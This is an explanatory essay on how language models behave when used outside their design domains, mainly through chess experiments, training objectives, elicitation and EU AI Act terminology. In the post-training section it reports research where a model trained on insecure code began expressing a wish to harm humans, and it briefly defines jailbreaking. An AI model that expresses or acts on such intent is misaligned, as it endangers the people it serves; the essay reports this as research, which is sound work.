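# Language models used outside their design domains, and the incentives nobody foresaw

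## Design domain, training objective and incentive

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Companies build these models for general work with text, and people then find other uses for them. Hobbyists have had GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, play chess by continuing the written record of a game, and AI Dungeon used it to narrate a text adventure. In uses like these, a model often behaves as if it had a different goal from its user's. For example, it continues a chess game in a typical way when the user wants it to win.

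Sometimes a language model fails because it cannot do the task. In other cases, it fails because of how developers trained it or the text the user gave it, and describing those cases requires specific terms.

### Next-token prediction

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, a page on one size of the model from a company that hosts models for download. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as nothing more than a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. During training, a program feeds the model a text, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this probability rises.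 The quantity that the procedure drives down is the loss, a sum over all tokens of the text:

L = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A token adds nothing to the loss L if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 1/2, and 4.6 if it was 1/100 (using natural logarithms). The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so L is also the negative logarithm of the text's probability. A low loss therefore means that the model assigns a high probability to what people wrote.

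People also make mistakes when they write. Suppose that after the words "The dog wagged", 70 percent of writers put "its" and 30 percent put "it's". A model that gives "its" the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q) on that token, which is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that gave the correct spelling a probability of 99 percent would have an average loss of 1.39. The loss has no term for spelling, truth or winning a game, so training pushes the model to reproduce the error at the rate at which people make it.

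A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, as GPT-2 was. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. Nobody had to label the text, because the next token serves as the label.

### Conditioning on an author

A base model's predictions depend on everything already in the text. This dependence is called conditioning. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a short story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect.

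Andreas built a toy case to find out why training on prediction should lead to this. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author and doesn't name its author. He generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them. Although the articles contradict one another, 31 percent of the new ones he sampled from the network fitted an A-type author and 33 percent a B-type author, close to the shares in the data. A linear classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98 percent accuracy.

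That is about the best anyone could do. If the two sets share no statement and each token stands for one statement, an O-type author will draw the first five statements from a single set in one article out of 16. A perfect guesser would get only those articles wrong, or one in 48 overall. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time. The network's internal record of the author therefore does steer its output.

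One can write the mechanism as a sum over possible authors a:

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) · p(next | a, text)

Each new piece of text changes the first factor, the weight on each kind of author, and so changes the prediction. A network that predicts well on text by many authors has to behave roughly as if it computed this sum, though it need not do so explicitly.

Experiments on real text also support this. Andreas reports that Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it agreed with the ratings 92 percent of the time. When the researchers forced that unit high or low, the network wrote praise or complaint accordingly. Li and colleagues found a similar internal record of the situation a text describes. When they edited a model's record of a beaker from full to empty, the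 model stopped generating instructions to pour it out.

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their users and makers want, have a similar picture that they call simulators. In a September 2022 essay of that title, recounted by Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a trained model like GPT is more like a rule for continuing a text, and that characters with goals are among the things the rule can produce. On this view, such models fit none of the older categories, such as the agent that pursues a goal or the oracle that answers questions. Bereska and Gavves (2023) state the view as two hypotheses in *Taming Simulators*. According to the simulator hypothesis, a model optimised hard enough for text prediction will simulate the causal processes that led to the text. The prediction orthogonality hypothesis, which they take from janus, holds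 that such a model can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill at it. In their example, a good predictor gives the hero of a story enemies because stories usually have them, even though this makes the hero worse off.

The simulator hypothesis describes a limit, and real models may be far from it. The word "simulate" can also mislead, because prediction can demand more than the author could do. An author writing a table of products and their prime factors can start from the factors, but a predictor that sees the product first has the much harder task of factorising it. The weaker claim, that text shifts a model between kinds of author, has better support, though Andreas qualifies even this. He says the experiments show narrow slices of belief and intention, and he opens with a GPT-3 sample that can't be attributed to a single author with a coherent memory, since its narrator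 never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and also ate it throughout her childhood.

### Post-training

Few members of the public use a base model directly. When given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Conditioning alone can partly fix this. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recall in *The Persona Selection Model* that Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

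Developers then adjust the model's parameters in post-training, using dialogues between a user and an assistant. They train on written demonstrations, human ratings of replies, or automatic rewards, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. The training objective, which is the quantity that training optimizes, is then no longer only the prediction of web text.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model is still best described as a writer of characters after post-training. Bereska and Gavves hold that reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that uses rewards, turns a simulator into an agent with its own goals. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly refines one of the many characters the base model could already write, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Their best evidence comes from odd side effects of training. When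 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, it began to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. This broader effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The model seems to have learned what sort of person would write such code unasked.

If that reading is right, rewarding a model for one kind of task also changes its behaviour in tasks that nobody rewarded, and its maker cannot predict those changes from the reward. Anthropic, which makes Claude, concedes that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is.

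### The senses of "design domain"

A model's design domain is the range of tasks and conditions its makers prepared it for. That preparation includes the training text, the behaviour that training rewarded, and the uses the makers had in mind and tested, each of which may imply a different domain.

A hypothetical chain of garden centres in Wales post-trains a general model on conversations about plant care and puts it on its website. During post-training, staff rated the model's replies, which were all in English, and tended to give higher ratings to those that agreed with the customer. A question in English about a yellowing fern is inside the design domain, whether that means what the firm rewarded, intended or tested. The firm also intends the model to answer the same question in Welsh, since many of its customers speak Welsh, but nobody rewarded or tested replies in that language. A request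 for a knitting pattern is outside the domain in all three senses, though the reply may be quite good because the web text used to train the original model probably contains thousands of patterns. If a customer insists that her overwatered cactus needs more water, the model has been rewarded for agreeing with her, which the firm never intended.

Chess is much like the knitting pattern. Marks and colleagues say that a model needs to understand the rules of chess to predict accurately how varied games continue, and they count this among the things that training on general text can teach. Such a model may have had a lot of practice at chess even though nobody wanted a chess player. Without further qualification, "out-of-domain use" means use for a job outside what the maker intended and tested, however much or little the training data or rewards have to do with that job.

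Distribution shift differs from use outside a design domain. It is a statistical difference between the inputs a model receives in use and its training data, regardless of what anyone intended. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, describes such a shift in its own evaluation. Many of the standard test sets contained text unlike the web pages used for training, such as shuffled sentences, punctuation detached from its words, and a placeholder for unknown words that occurred only 26 times in 40 billion bytes of training text. The developers meant to test GPT-2 on language-modelling data, so this shift occurred within the intended use. The garden-centre model's knitting pattern is the reverse case, an unintended use on familiar text.

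Misuse, in the everyday sense, depends on the user's purpose or the harm done. Having a model write fraudulent emails is misuse even if its maker built it to write emails. Jailbreaking means writing prompts to get around a refusal or another of the developers' safeguards. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot to play chess is using it outside its design domain, but usually isn't misusing or jailbreaking it. A stronger safeguard may stop a jailbreak, but it doesn't help a user who makes an ordinary request for something the model does badly.

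### How makers and lawmakers draw the line

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2, a short document describing the model's intended uses and limitations, and Hugging Face quotes its main passages. OpenAI expected the primary users to be AI researchers and practitioners. It also listed likely secondary uses: writing assistance, creative writing and art, and entertainment, including "Creation of games, chat bots, and amusing generations." A text adventure narrated by the model clearly fits that description. Playing chess does not obviously fit, because creating a game is different from trying to win one. OpenAI neither listed chess nor ruled it out.

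OpenAI declined to support any use that requires the generated text to be true, because models like GPT-2 do not distinguish fact from fiction. It also advised against putting the model into systems that interact with people unless the deployer had first studied the relevant biases. Neither exclusion is limited to a particular subject, and the first can apply to uses that nobody had thought of. Chess also requires correct output, since a move has to be legal in the position on the board, so a careful reader of the model card might have expected trouble there. Even if someone had foreseen this use, they would still have had to test the model on it. The results Hugging Face gives for the model are all on text-prediction benchmarks, and none of them involves a game.

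In the European Commission's edition of the EU's AI Act, *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The intended purpose therefore depends on what the provider states, not on what the training data contain or what post-training rewarded. The Act also defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so under this definition an AI shop assistant that plays chess badly is not performing poorly.

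The Act's other term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", covers use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It requires no bad intent. The customer who asks the garden centre for a knitting pattern would be misusing the system in this sense if the firm could reasonably have foreseen her request.

These terms suit a product with one function. The same article defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, which makes it hard to say which uses depart from its purpose. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observes that the concept comes from product-safety law and fits general-purpose systems poorly. He reports that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use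 policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids the use of its assistant Copilot for filtering job applications, but someone at another company screens CVs with it anyway. That company may have changed the system's intended purpose and taken on the duties of a high-risk provider without noticing. A provider can therefore change which uses count as intended by editing its policy, without changing the model.

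### Objectives, goals and apparent aims

A model's training objective is fixed once training ends. The task goal is what the user wants from the model in the job at hand. An observer may also describe the model's behaviour as if the model had an aim. Treating any two of these as the same causes much confusion.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Andreas discusses, shows how a model's training objective can differ from the goal of the task it is given. The researchers wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, many of them about urban legends and common misunderstandings. The task was to answer truthfully. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the models were right about 38 percent of the time, and the large models did worse than the small ones. This would be odd if the models had been trained to give true answers, but it is unsurprising if they learned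 to match what people write. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to attribute the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, to say that they wanted truthful answers, and to include sample answers that were true but unrelated to the test questions. The share of true answers rose to 58 percent. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 percent.

The model's apparent aim changed with the prompt, although its parameters and the objective that had shaped them stayed the same. The helpful prompt combined a description of the speaker with examples, so we cannot tell which of the two improved the answers. The remaining 42 percent of answers that were wrong may reflect missing knowledge as much as the model imitating the wrong author. The models are also old by now, but the result still shows that a false answer does not prove the model was unable to give a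 true one.

A model's incentive can mean any feature of training or deployment that favours one behaviour over others, whether or not anyone intended it. Applied to a person, the word suggests a reward that she wants and expects, but a model need not want anything to have an incentive in this sense, just as mowing a lawn favours low-growing plants. In the spelling example, the loss favours "it's" in three cases out of ten. The garden centre's ratings favour agreement with the customer. Deployment can add incentives without further training, for instance when a company compares two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that people return to more often.

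Whether the model also develops a desire is a separate empirical question, and Andreas offers a way to make it precise. He counts a component of the model's state as a desire if it carries a lot of information about what the agent does but does not depend on what the agent has observed. Researchers can look for such a component, at least in principle. Behaviour alone supports only the weaker claim that the model appears to have an aim. An incentive in training makes a behaviour more likely, but does not settle which internal mechanism produces it.

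### Chess games as text, and ratings

Chess suits the study of these distinctions because a game has a written form, clear rules and a winner. The usual written form is PGN, Portable Game Notation. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), by readers of the newsgroup rec.games.chess, describes it as a standard for chess data in plain text files that people can read and write easily and programs can parse easily. A file opens with a header of tags in brackets and continues with the moves. Here is an invented one:

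```
[White "Player One"]
[Black "Player Two"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2000"]
[BlackElo "1800"]

1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Bb4
```

Each numbered pair gives White's move and then Black's. A capital letter stands for the piece (N for knight, B for bishop), no letter means a pawn, and the rest gives the square where the piece lands. The file does not show the board, so anyone who continues the record has to work out the position from the moves. The players' names, their ratings and even the result (1-0 means that White won) come before the first move. A model that predicts text uses such a header in the same way as the remark that Pat is a physicist.

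The two Elo tags, which *PGN Reference* lists among the standard's supplemental tags, hold the players' ratings. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, after the physicist Arpad Elo, and its use lies in the difference between two of them. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For the players above, D is 200, the power of ten comes to about 0.32, and White's expected score is about 0.76. Over a hundred games that means some 76 points, which could be 76 wins and 24 losses or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. At equal ratings the expected score is 0.5, and at a lead of 400 points it is 0.91. One can also run the calculation backwards and estimate a newcomer's strength from its results against opponents with known ratings. This works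 for a language model as for anyone else, except that the formula assumes a finished game between players who keep to the rules. Whoever rates a language model has to decide first what an illegal move costs.

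## Chess as text: predicting a game rather than winning it

### GPT-2 and the lost queen

In 2019 Scott Alexander argued on his blog Slate Star Codex that people could use GPT-2 not only to write essays but to work on almost any problem they could write down as text. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, or training it further on a narrower collection of texts, to write poems and then folk songs in a notation that spells out music in letters. Alexander (2020) recounts in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* that he then asked Branwen whether GPT-2 could also learn chess, since millions of games exist in written form. Branwen passed the idea to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who had a version of GPT-2 playing within a week.

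The model received only the moves so far, and nobody gave it the rules. Alexander, who plays chess once every couple of years, took White and gave checkmate on move 26. The game turned on these moves:

```
11. O-O Bg4 12. Qe1 Nd7 13. Ne4 Qa5 14. Qxa5
```

Here O-O stands for castling, in which the king and a rook move together, Q is a queen, and x marks a capture. White's knight moved to e4 and attacked the black queen. GPT-2 moved the queen to a5, where the white queen on e1 could take it along an open diagonal. A reader named ggreer ran the game through a chess engine, a program that searches for good moves, and found that the game had been close until that move. ggreer explained that a black queen on a5 often gives check because the white king starts on e1. In this game, White had castled and then moved the queen to e1. Alexander's clumsy opening happened to resemble the Indian Game, a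 standard opening, and GPT-2 had continued with moves that suit the Indian Game.

Another reader, Gurkenglas, argued that GPT-2 was only predicting how the game would continue, not competing. If Alexander made a serious mistake, it might continue the game as if both players were bad. Doctor Mist, also a reader, asked how anyone could tell predicting from competing, since the people in the training games were presumably trying to win.

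Predicting a game looks different from trying to win it only in positions where the likely move is not the good move. The best-known moment of the game, the loss of the queen, is a poor example because people rarely put a queen where the opponent can simply take it. An accurate predictor of human games would have avoided a5, just as a strong player would. GPT-2 probably lost track of where the pieces stood. Branwen had already pointed out that the model had to rebuild the whole position from the list of moves every time, and he expected it to play much better if someone wrote out the board next to each move.

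### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had trained to follow instructions but which continues a text instead of answering in a chat. Slatton (2023) had just failed to get decent chess out of GPT-4's chat version. He found that the new model readily beat level 4 of Stockfish, a strong engine with adjustable levels, and lost respectably to level 5. He rated those levels at 1700 and 2000 and the model at about 1800. The Elo formula gives an 1800-rated player an expected score of 0.64 against level 4 and 0.24 against level 5, which roughly fits his description.

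Other users arrived at similar figures, and *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* gives a range of 1800 to 2000. All these estimates depend on the opponent's rating. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) later measured some of Stockfish's levels on the chess website Lichess and put level 3 at 1842, above Slatton's figure for level 4. The model may therefore have been a couple of hundred points stronger than he thought. In another user's test, which Slatton shared, the model played 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7 percent of its 8,000 moves were legal. The other 24 or so moves could have forfeited up to 24 of the 180 games if an illegal move lost the game.

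In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) describes connecting the model to Lichess and losing to it. His program sent it a PGN header and the moves so far. The header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and gave the result as a draw. Carlini suspected that these details made little difference, though he did not test this. He guessed that the model played well because most games people post online are good, so the usual next move tends to be a good move.

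Carlini saw the model make no illegal moves in a few thousand. The closest it came was when a colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O, and the model continued the record with "-O". This changed the colleague's move to O-O-O, castling queenside. An ordinary chess program could not do this, because it chooses only its own moves. A text predictor continues the record from wherever it ends, and Carlini's program had not put a space after the move to mark it as finished.

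The reader ggreer had wanted to try the Bongcloud on GPT-2. This is a terrible joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. Carlini tried it on the newer model, which brought out its own king, one of the worst replies. He supposes that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not serious and that their opponents often copy it, as happened in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The usual reply here is a bad one, and the model played it. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, since the model regularly makes sensible developing moves, and almost any of them would have been better. However, this was a single exchange, and a header with Carlsen's name and a draw may have made a joke game more likely.

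Carlini next measured the model's play on puzzles from Lichess, which publishes 3.5 million of them. Each is a position from a real game in which the player has to find the best moves. The puzzle file shows only the position, but the model needs the record of the game, so he traced several thousand puzzles back to their original games. The model had to get the whole solution right. It solved one puzzle rated 2600 and failed some trivial ones, including one where it only had to push a pawn.

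He then kept the same puzzle positions but changed the moves that led to them, using a program called proofgame. The new sequences of moves were legal but absurd. In one, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to turn a pawn into a knight. A conventional engine would find the same best move either way, because it works from the board. The language model solved only about half as many puzzles when the earlier moves were implausible.

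Carlini gives two possible explanations. Strange moves may make the text look like a game between weak players, so the model predicts a weak next move even though it could solve the puzzle. Or they may disrupt the model's internal record of the board, leaving it unable to solve the puzzle because it no longer has the right position.

### How much one blunder can matter

The weak-player explanation needs nothing beyond conditioning, and a small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that the two players in any game are equally strong, and that before the first move there is a 0.7 chance that they are strong players and a 0.3 chance that they are weak. A strong player blunders on 2 percent of moves and a weak one on 20 percent. A strong player makes a good move 90 percent of the time and a weak one 50 percent, and the remaining moves are neither good moves nor blunders. At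 the start, the chance of a good move is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Now one of the players blunders. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the players are strong falls to

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.014 / 0.074 ≈ 0.19

and the chance that the next move is good falls to

0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58

A second blunder lowers the two figures to about 0.02 and 0.51, so the first causes most of the drop. Each good move multiplies the odds that the players are strong by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, while a blunder divides them by ten, so it takes four good moves to make up for one blunder. A blunder by either player has the same effect. The model's own moves are part of the record too, so one blunder can make its later moves worse, regardless of how the opponent responds.

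A language model gets the lowest loss by predicting good moves as often as players actually make them, just as it does by predicting the common misspelling of "its" at its real rate. This is a problem only for someone who wants to win.

A header with high ratings should protect against this. If the header raises the initial probability that the players are strong to 0.99, a single blunder lowers it only to 0.91, and the chance of a good move stays at 0.86. In practice, the protection depends on how much weight the model gives to ratings when the moves contradict them.

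### Weak players or a lost board

Carlini counted both illegal moves and poor moves as failures, so the drop in solved puzzles does not favour either of his explanations. Counting them separately would help, because a model that predicts weak players should still make legal moves, with mistakes like theirs, while a model that has lost track of the board should try to move pieces that are no longer there.

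An experimenter can also test directly whether a model keeps track of the board. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) shows that simple prompts are enough for this if the notation is suitable. When the notation gives each move as a start square and an end square, as in e2e4, the experimenter can end the prompt after a start square and check whether the model continues with a square that the piece there could reach. Another test would change only the ratings in the game's header. A rating contains no information about where the pieces are, so if a higher rating improved the model's play, the earlier play must have been worse at least partly because the model inferred that the players were weak.

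Looking inside the model would be better still, but OpenAI has not released the parameters of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher who found its chess "almost magical", trained small models that he could inspect.

### Inside Chess-GPT

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, downloaded 16 million human games from Lichess and trained two networks on them from scratch, one with 25 million parameters in 8 layers and the other with 50 million in 16. He calls both Chess-GPT, and he trained them only to predict the next character of a game written in PGN. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against Stockfish's lowest level, which he estimates at about 1300 Elo. He also checked 100 of its games and found that by the tenth turn none matched any game in the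 training data, so it was not replaying games from memory.

He used linear probes to find out whether the network keeps a record of the board. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity, here 512 numbers, and computes one weighted sum for each possible answer. For each square, a probe chose from 13 answers, either empty or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. On 10,000 new games, the best probes on the larger network classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Probes on an untrained network with random parameters reached 74.7 percent, because many squares are easy to guess. A linear probe is too simple to work out a position from a list of moves, so the network must have worked it out. But if errors fell independently across the board's 64 squares, an accuracy of 99.6 percent per square would give a completely correct board only about 77 percent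 of the time.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen edited the network's record of the board to see whether its moves changed. In 5,000 positions, he found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the internal activity, leaving the written moves as they were. If the network relied on the record, it should then move as though the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent. The method is crude, and in one example it also blurred the network's record of other pawns, but it shows that the record affects the moves.

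Karvonen then tested whether the model represents the players' skill. The training text contained no ratings, but Lichess had them, so he trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. He had first tried to predict the exact rating, but the advantage there was smaller, with an average error of 150 points compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most players in his data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, and it is hard to tell a 1700-rated player from a 1900-rated one by their moves alone.

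Karvonen's next experiment bears most directly on Carlini's puzzle. He started games with 20 random moves before the networks took over. The larger network's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent, and the skill probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as played by weak players. He then built a skill vector by averaging the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added this vector to the network's activity during play. The table gives the networks' percentage scores over 5,000 games for each setting, counting a draw as half a win.

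| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The vector added 26.5 points to the larger network's score after a random start, about half of the drop caused by the random moves. After a normal start it added less than 3 points. The vector therefore helps mainly after random moves, which fits the idea that the network was predicting weak players in those games. Karvonen suggests that the gain after a normal start may also have been small because the players in his data had an average rating of 1690, already better than the network could play.

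Karvonen used chess engines to test whether the random moves had changed scores by producing lopsided positions. He reported in a discussion thread, where he comments as karvonenadam, that Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2 percent against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves. A fall of more than 50 points therefore needs another explanation. However, the stronger engine always had White, which may have helped it in random positions, and Karvonen was not sure what to make of the results.

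Half of the loss remains unexplained. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same experiments, Karvonen says he cannot tell whether the network performs poorly on positions so unlike its training data or whether a better intervention would recover more. Running the board probes on games with random starts would be a good next step. If the probes were as accurate as usual, the network would still represent the position correctly, and the remaining loss would have to come from something else.

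Chess-GPT's inference that the players are weak explains a large part of the fall in its performance, perhaps half. It is reasonable to guess the same of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that model is much larger and was trained differently, and Carlini's move orders were strange in a different way from 20 random moves.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

It might seem that a model trained to imitate players could at best equal them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is true of a perfect imitator, under simplifying assumptions, as long as it chooses moves with exactly the probabilities it has learned. If k players contributed equally to the data, the model learns their average:

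f̄(move | position) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(move | position)

The expected result of playing this way is the average of the players' own results, which cannot be higher than the best player's result.

Users of most language models can adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the likeliest continuations. At temperature T, the sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves, equally often. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 60 percent of the time, just like the players. At 0.5, it does so 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90 percent, of the time. Close to zero, it does so practically 100 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the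 players, in which the move they most often agree on beats their scattered mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. They rated the networks from 300 games against Stockfish using Glicko-2, a system related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain a rating is. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, higher than any player in their training data. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures.

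Compared with a temperature of 1, the lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This unevenness makes sense in chess, where a weak player may play decently for a long time and then lose the game with a single move.

A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its cap. Zhang and colleagues think this is because voting helps only when players make different mistakes. They measured how varied the moves were in common positions and found less variety in the collections with higher caps. Their explanation is plausible, but a limit on what networks of this size can do would also produce the result. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen reports that his network with 50 million parameters also reached about 1500 after further training. He trained another on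 games in which Stockfish played White at a rating of 3200, and reports that it was only 100 to 200 points stronger than the one trained on human games, which left it far weaker than Stockfish.

Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most players share. If 60 percent of players fall for the same trap, the model will play into it every time at a temperature near zero. This limits how much a low temperature can help after a blunder. The 0.58 probability of a good move after a blunder, from the earlier calculation, is an average over many positions, so a model at low temperature won't always find one. Even weak players mostly find a good move in easy positions, but most of them may choose the same bad move in hard ones, where predicting weak players hurts the model's play most.

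Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors does not give a model ideas that no expert could have had. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill selection, a model draws on whichever expert is good at the problem, and in skill generalization, it combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could. Abreu and colleagues study all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts. Of the three, the capped chess networks provide evidence for denoising.

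A model can do all of this without trying to win. With the same parameters, a network plays like the average player it learned from at one temperature and better than all of those players at another. A high rating is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is trying to win, and the Bongcloud reply is better evidence.

### Whether anyone built these models for chess

Carlini wrote that OpenAI had designed GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct "to just write English text". People often describe the GPT-2 that played chess in the same way. Presser had trained that copy on chess games because he wanted it to play chess, so chess was well within its design domain, even though OpenAI had not intended GPT-2 for this use. Chess-GPT was trained only on chess.

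*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, mostly studies whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's answers. An appendix mentions that the data for GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction, included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Someone chose that threshold, presumably because they wanted the chess to be good. GPT-4's chess therefore did not come only from stray games on the web, but GPT-4 was still a general model, and filtering for quality does not amount to a plan to build a chess player.

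Burns and colleagues also point out that these records contain the moves people actually played, while a chess puzzle asks for the best move. They gave models from the GPT-4 family puzzles written as the list of moves that led to the position. Without any training on puzzles, the models did well enough to serve as a strong baseline. Fine-tuning them only on easy puzzles improved their average performance, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than before or slightly worse. The easy puzzles may have taught the models what sort of answer to expect, much as a blunder does in a game, but the models might also have lost some of their earlier skill.

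People have only inferred that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a similar collection. When asked how much chess it had trained on, Slatton replied that nobody knew, but that he would not be surprised if it was every recorded professional game, since these fit into a few gigabytes. Karvonen wrote that he was "guessing" that the model's data resembled GPT-4's. The 1800 in OpenAI's filter is a minimum rating, so it does not by itself explain why users also estimated the model's rating at 1800. The average rating of players who pass the filter is higher, so a model that imitated them faithfully should score above 1800.

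Two other OpenAI models that continue text, davinci-002 and babbage-002, provide some indirect evidence of how much chess OpenAI used in training. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports the results of giving these models only the marker for the start of a new document and sampling at a temperature of 1. About 4 percent of davinci-002's documents were chess games, as were about 1 percent of babbage-002's. A base model sampled this way should produce each kind of document roughly as often as it occurred in training, so OpenAI probably used a lot of chess. Chess records are short, so they made up a smaller share of the text than of the documents. OpenAI might also have added the games in a later round of training.

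Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, noted that only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024 and thought that OpenAI's chess data explained this. That fits the other evidence, though companies differ in many ways besides their chess data.

The interpretation of Carlini's experiment with implausible move orders also depends on the training data. Chess-GPT trained on games by players of all levels, so it had many weak games to learn from. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct trained mainly on games by players above 1800, it had much less opportunity to learn how weak players continue. An absurd sequence of moves might then have been unlike its training data rather than recognizable as bad chess, making it more likely that the model lost track of the board than that it was predicting weak players. But ordinary web text also contains plenty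 of bad chess, so even a filter like GPT-4's would not rule out the second explanation.

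## Telling inability from a different aim

A model may make a bad move because it can't find a better one, or because it is doing something other than trying to win, such as continuing the game as weak players would. A model that can't find good moves needs more training or outside help, while one that is imitating weak players may only need a different prompt.

### Changing one thing at a time

To tell inability from a different aim, an experimenter can keep the task fixed and change only the conditioning or the elicitation. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or training to bring out an ability a model has but does not show by default. If the model then does much better on the same positions or against the same opponents, it probably already had the ability. Carlini's experiment with implausible move orders used this design, as did the truthfulness test in which Lin and colleagues attributed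 the answers to Professor Smith.

A sudden improvement in a model's play is evidence against inability, but it does not show what the model was doing before. If the model improved when the game's header listed higher player ratings, that would suggest it had been predicting weaker players. If it improved when shown a diagram of the board, it may have lost track of the pieces earlier. If it improved when given ten minutes to reason, it may have needed the time. Only a change that adds no information about the position, no skill and no computation is evidence of a different aim.

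If changing the prompt doesn't produce a jump in performance, that is weaker evidence, because a better prompt might still exist. Inability is more likely when many different attempts fail, and when the model makes errors it is unlikely to have learned by imitation. Illegal moves are a good example, since records of real games contain almost none.

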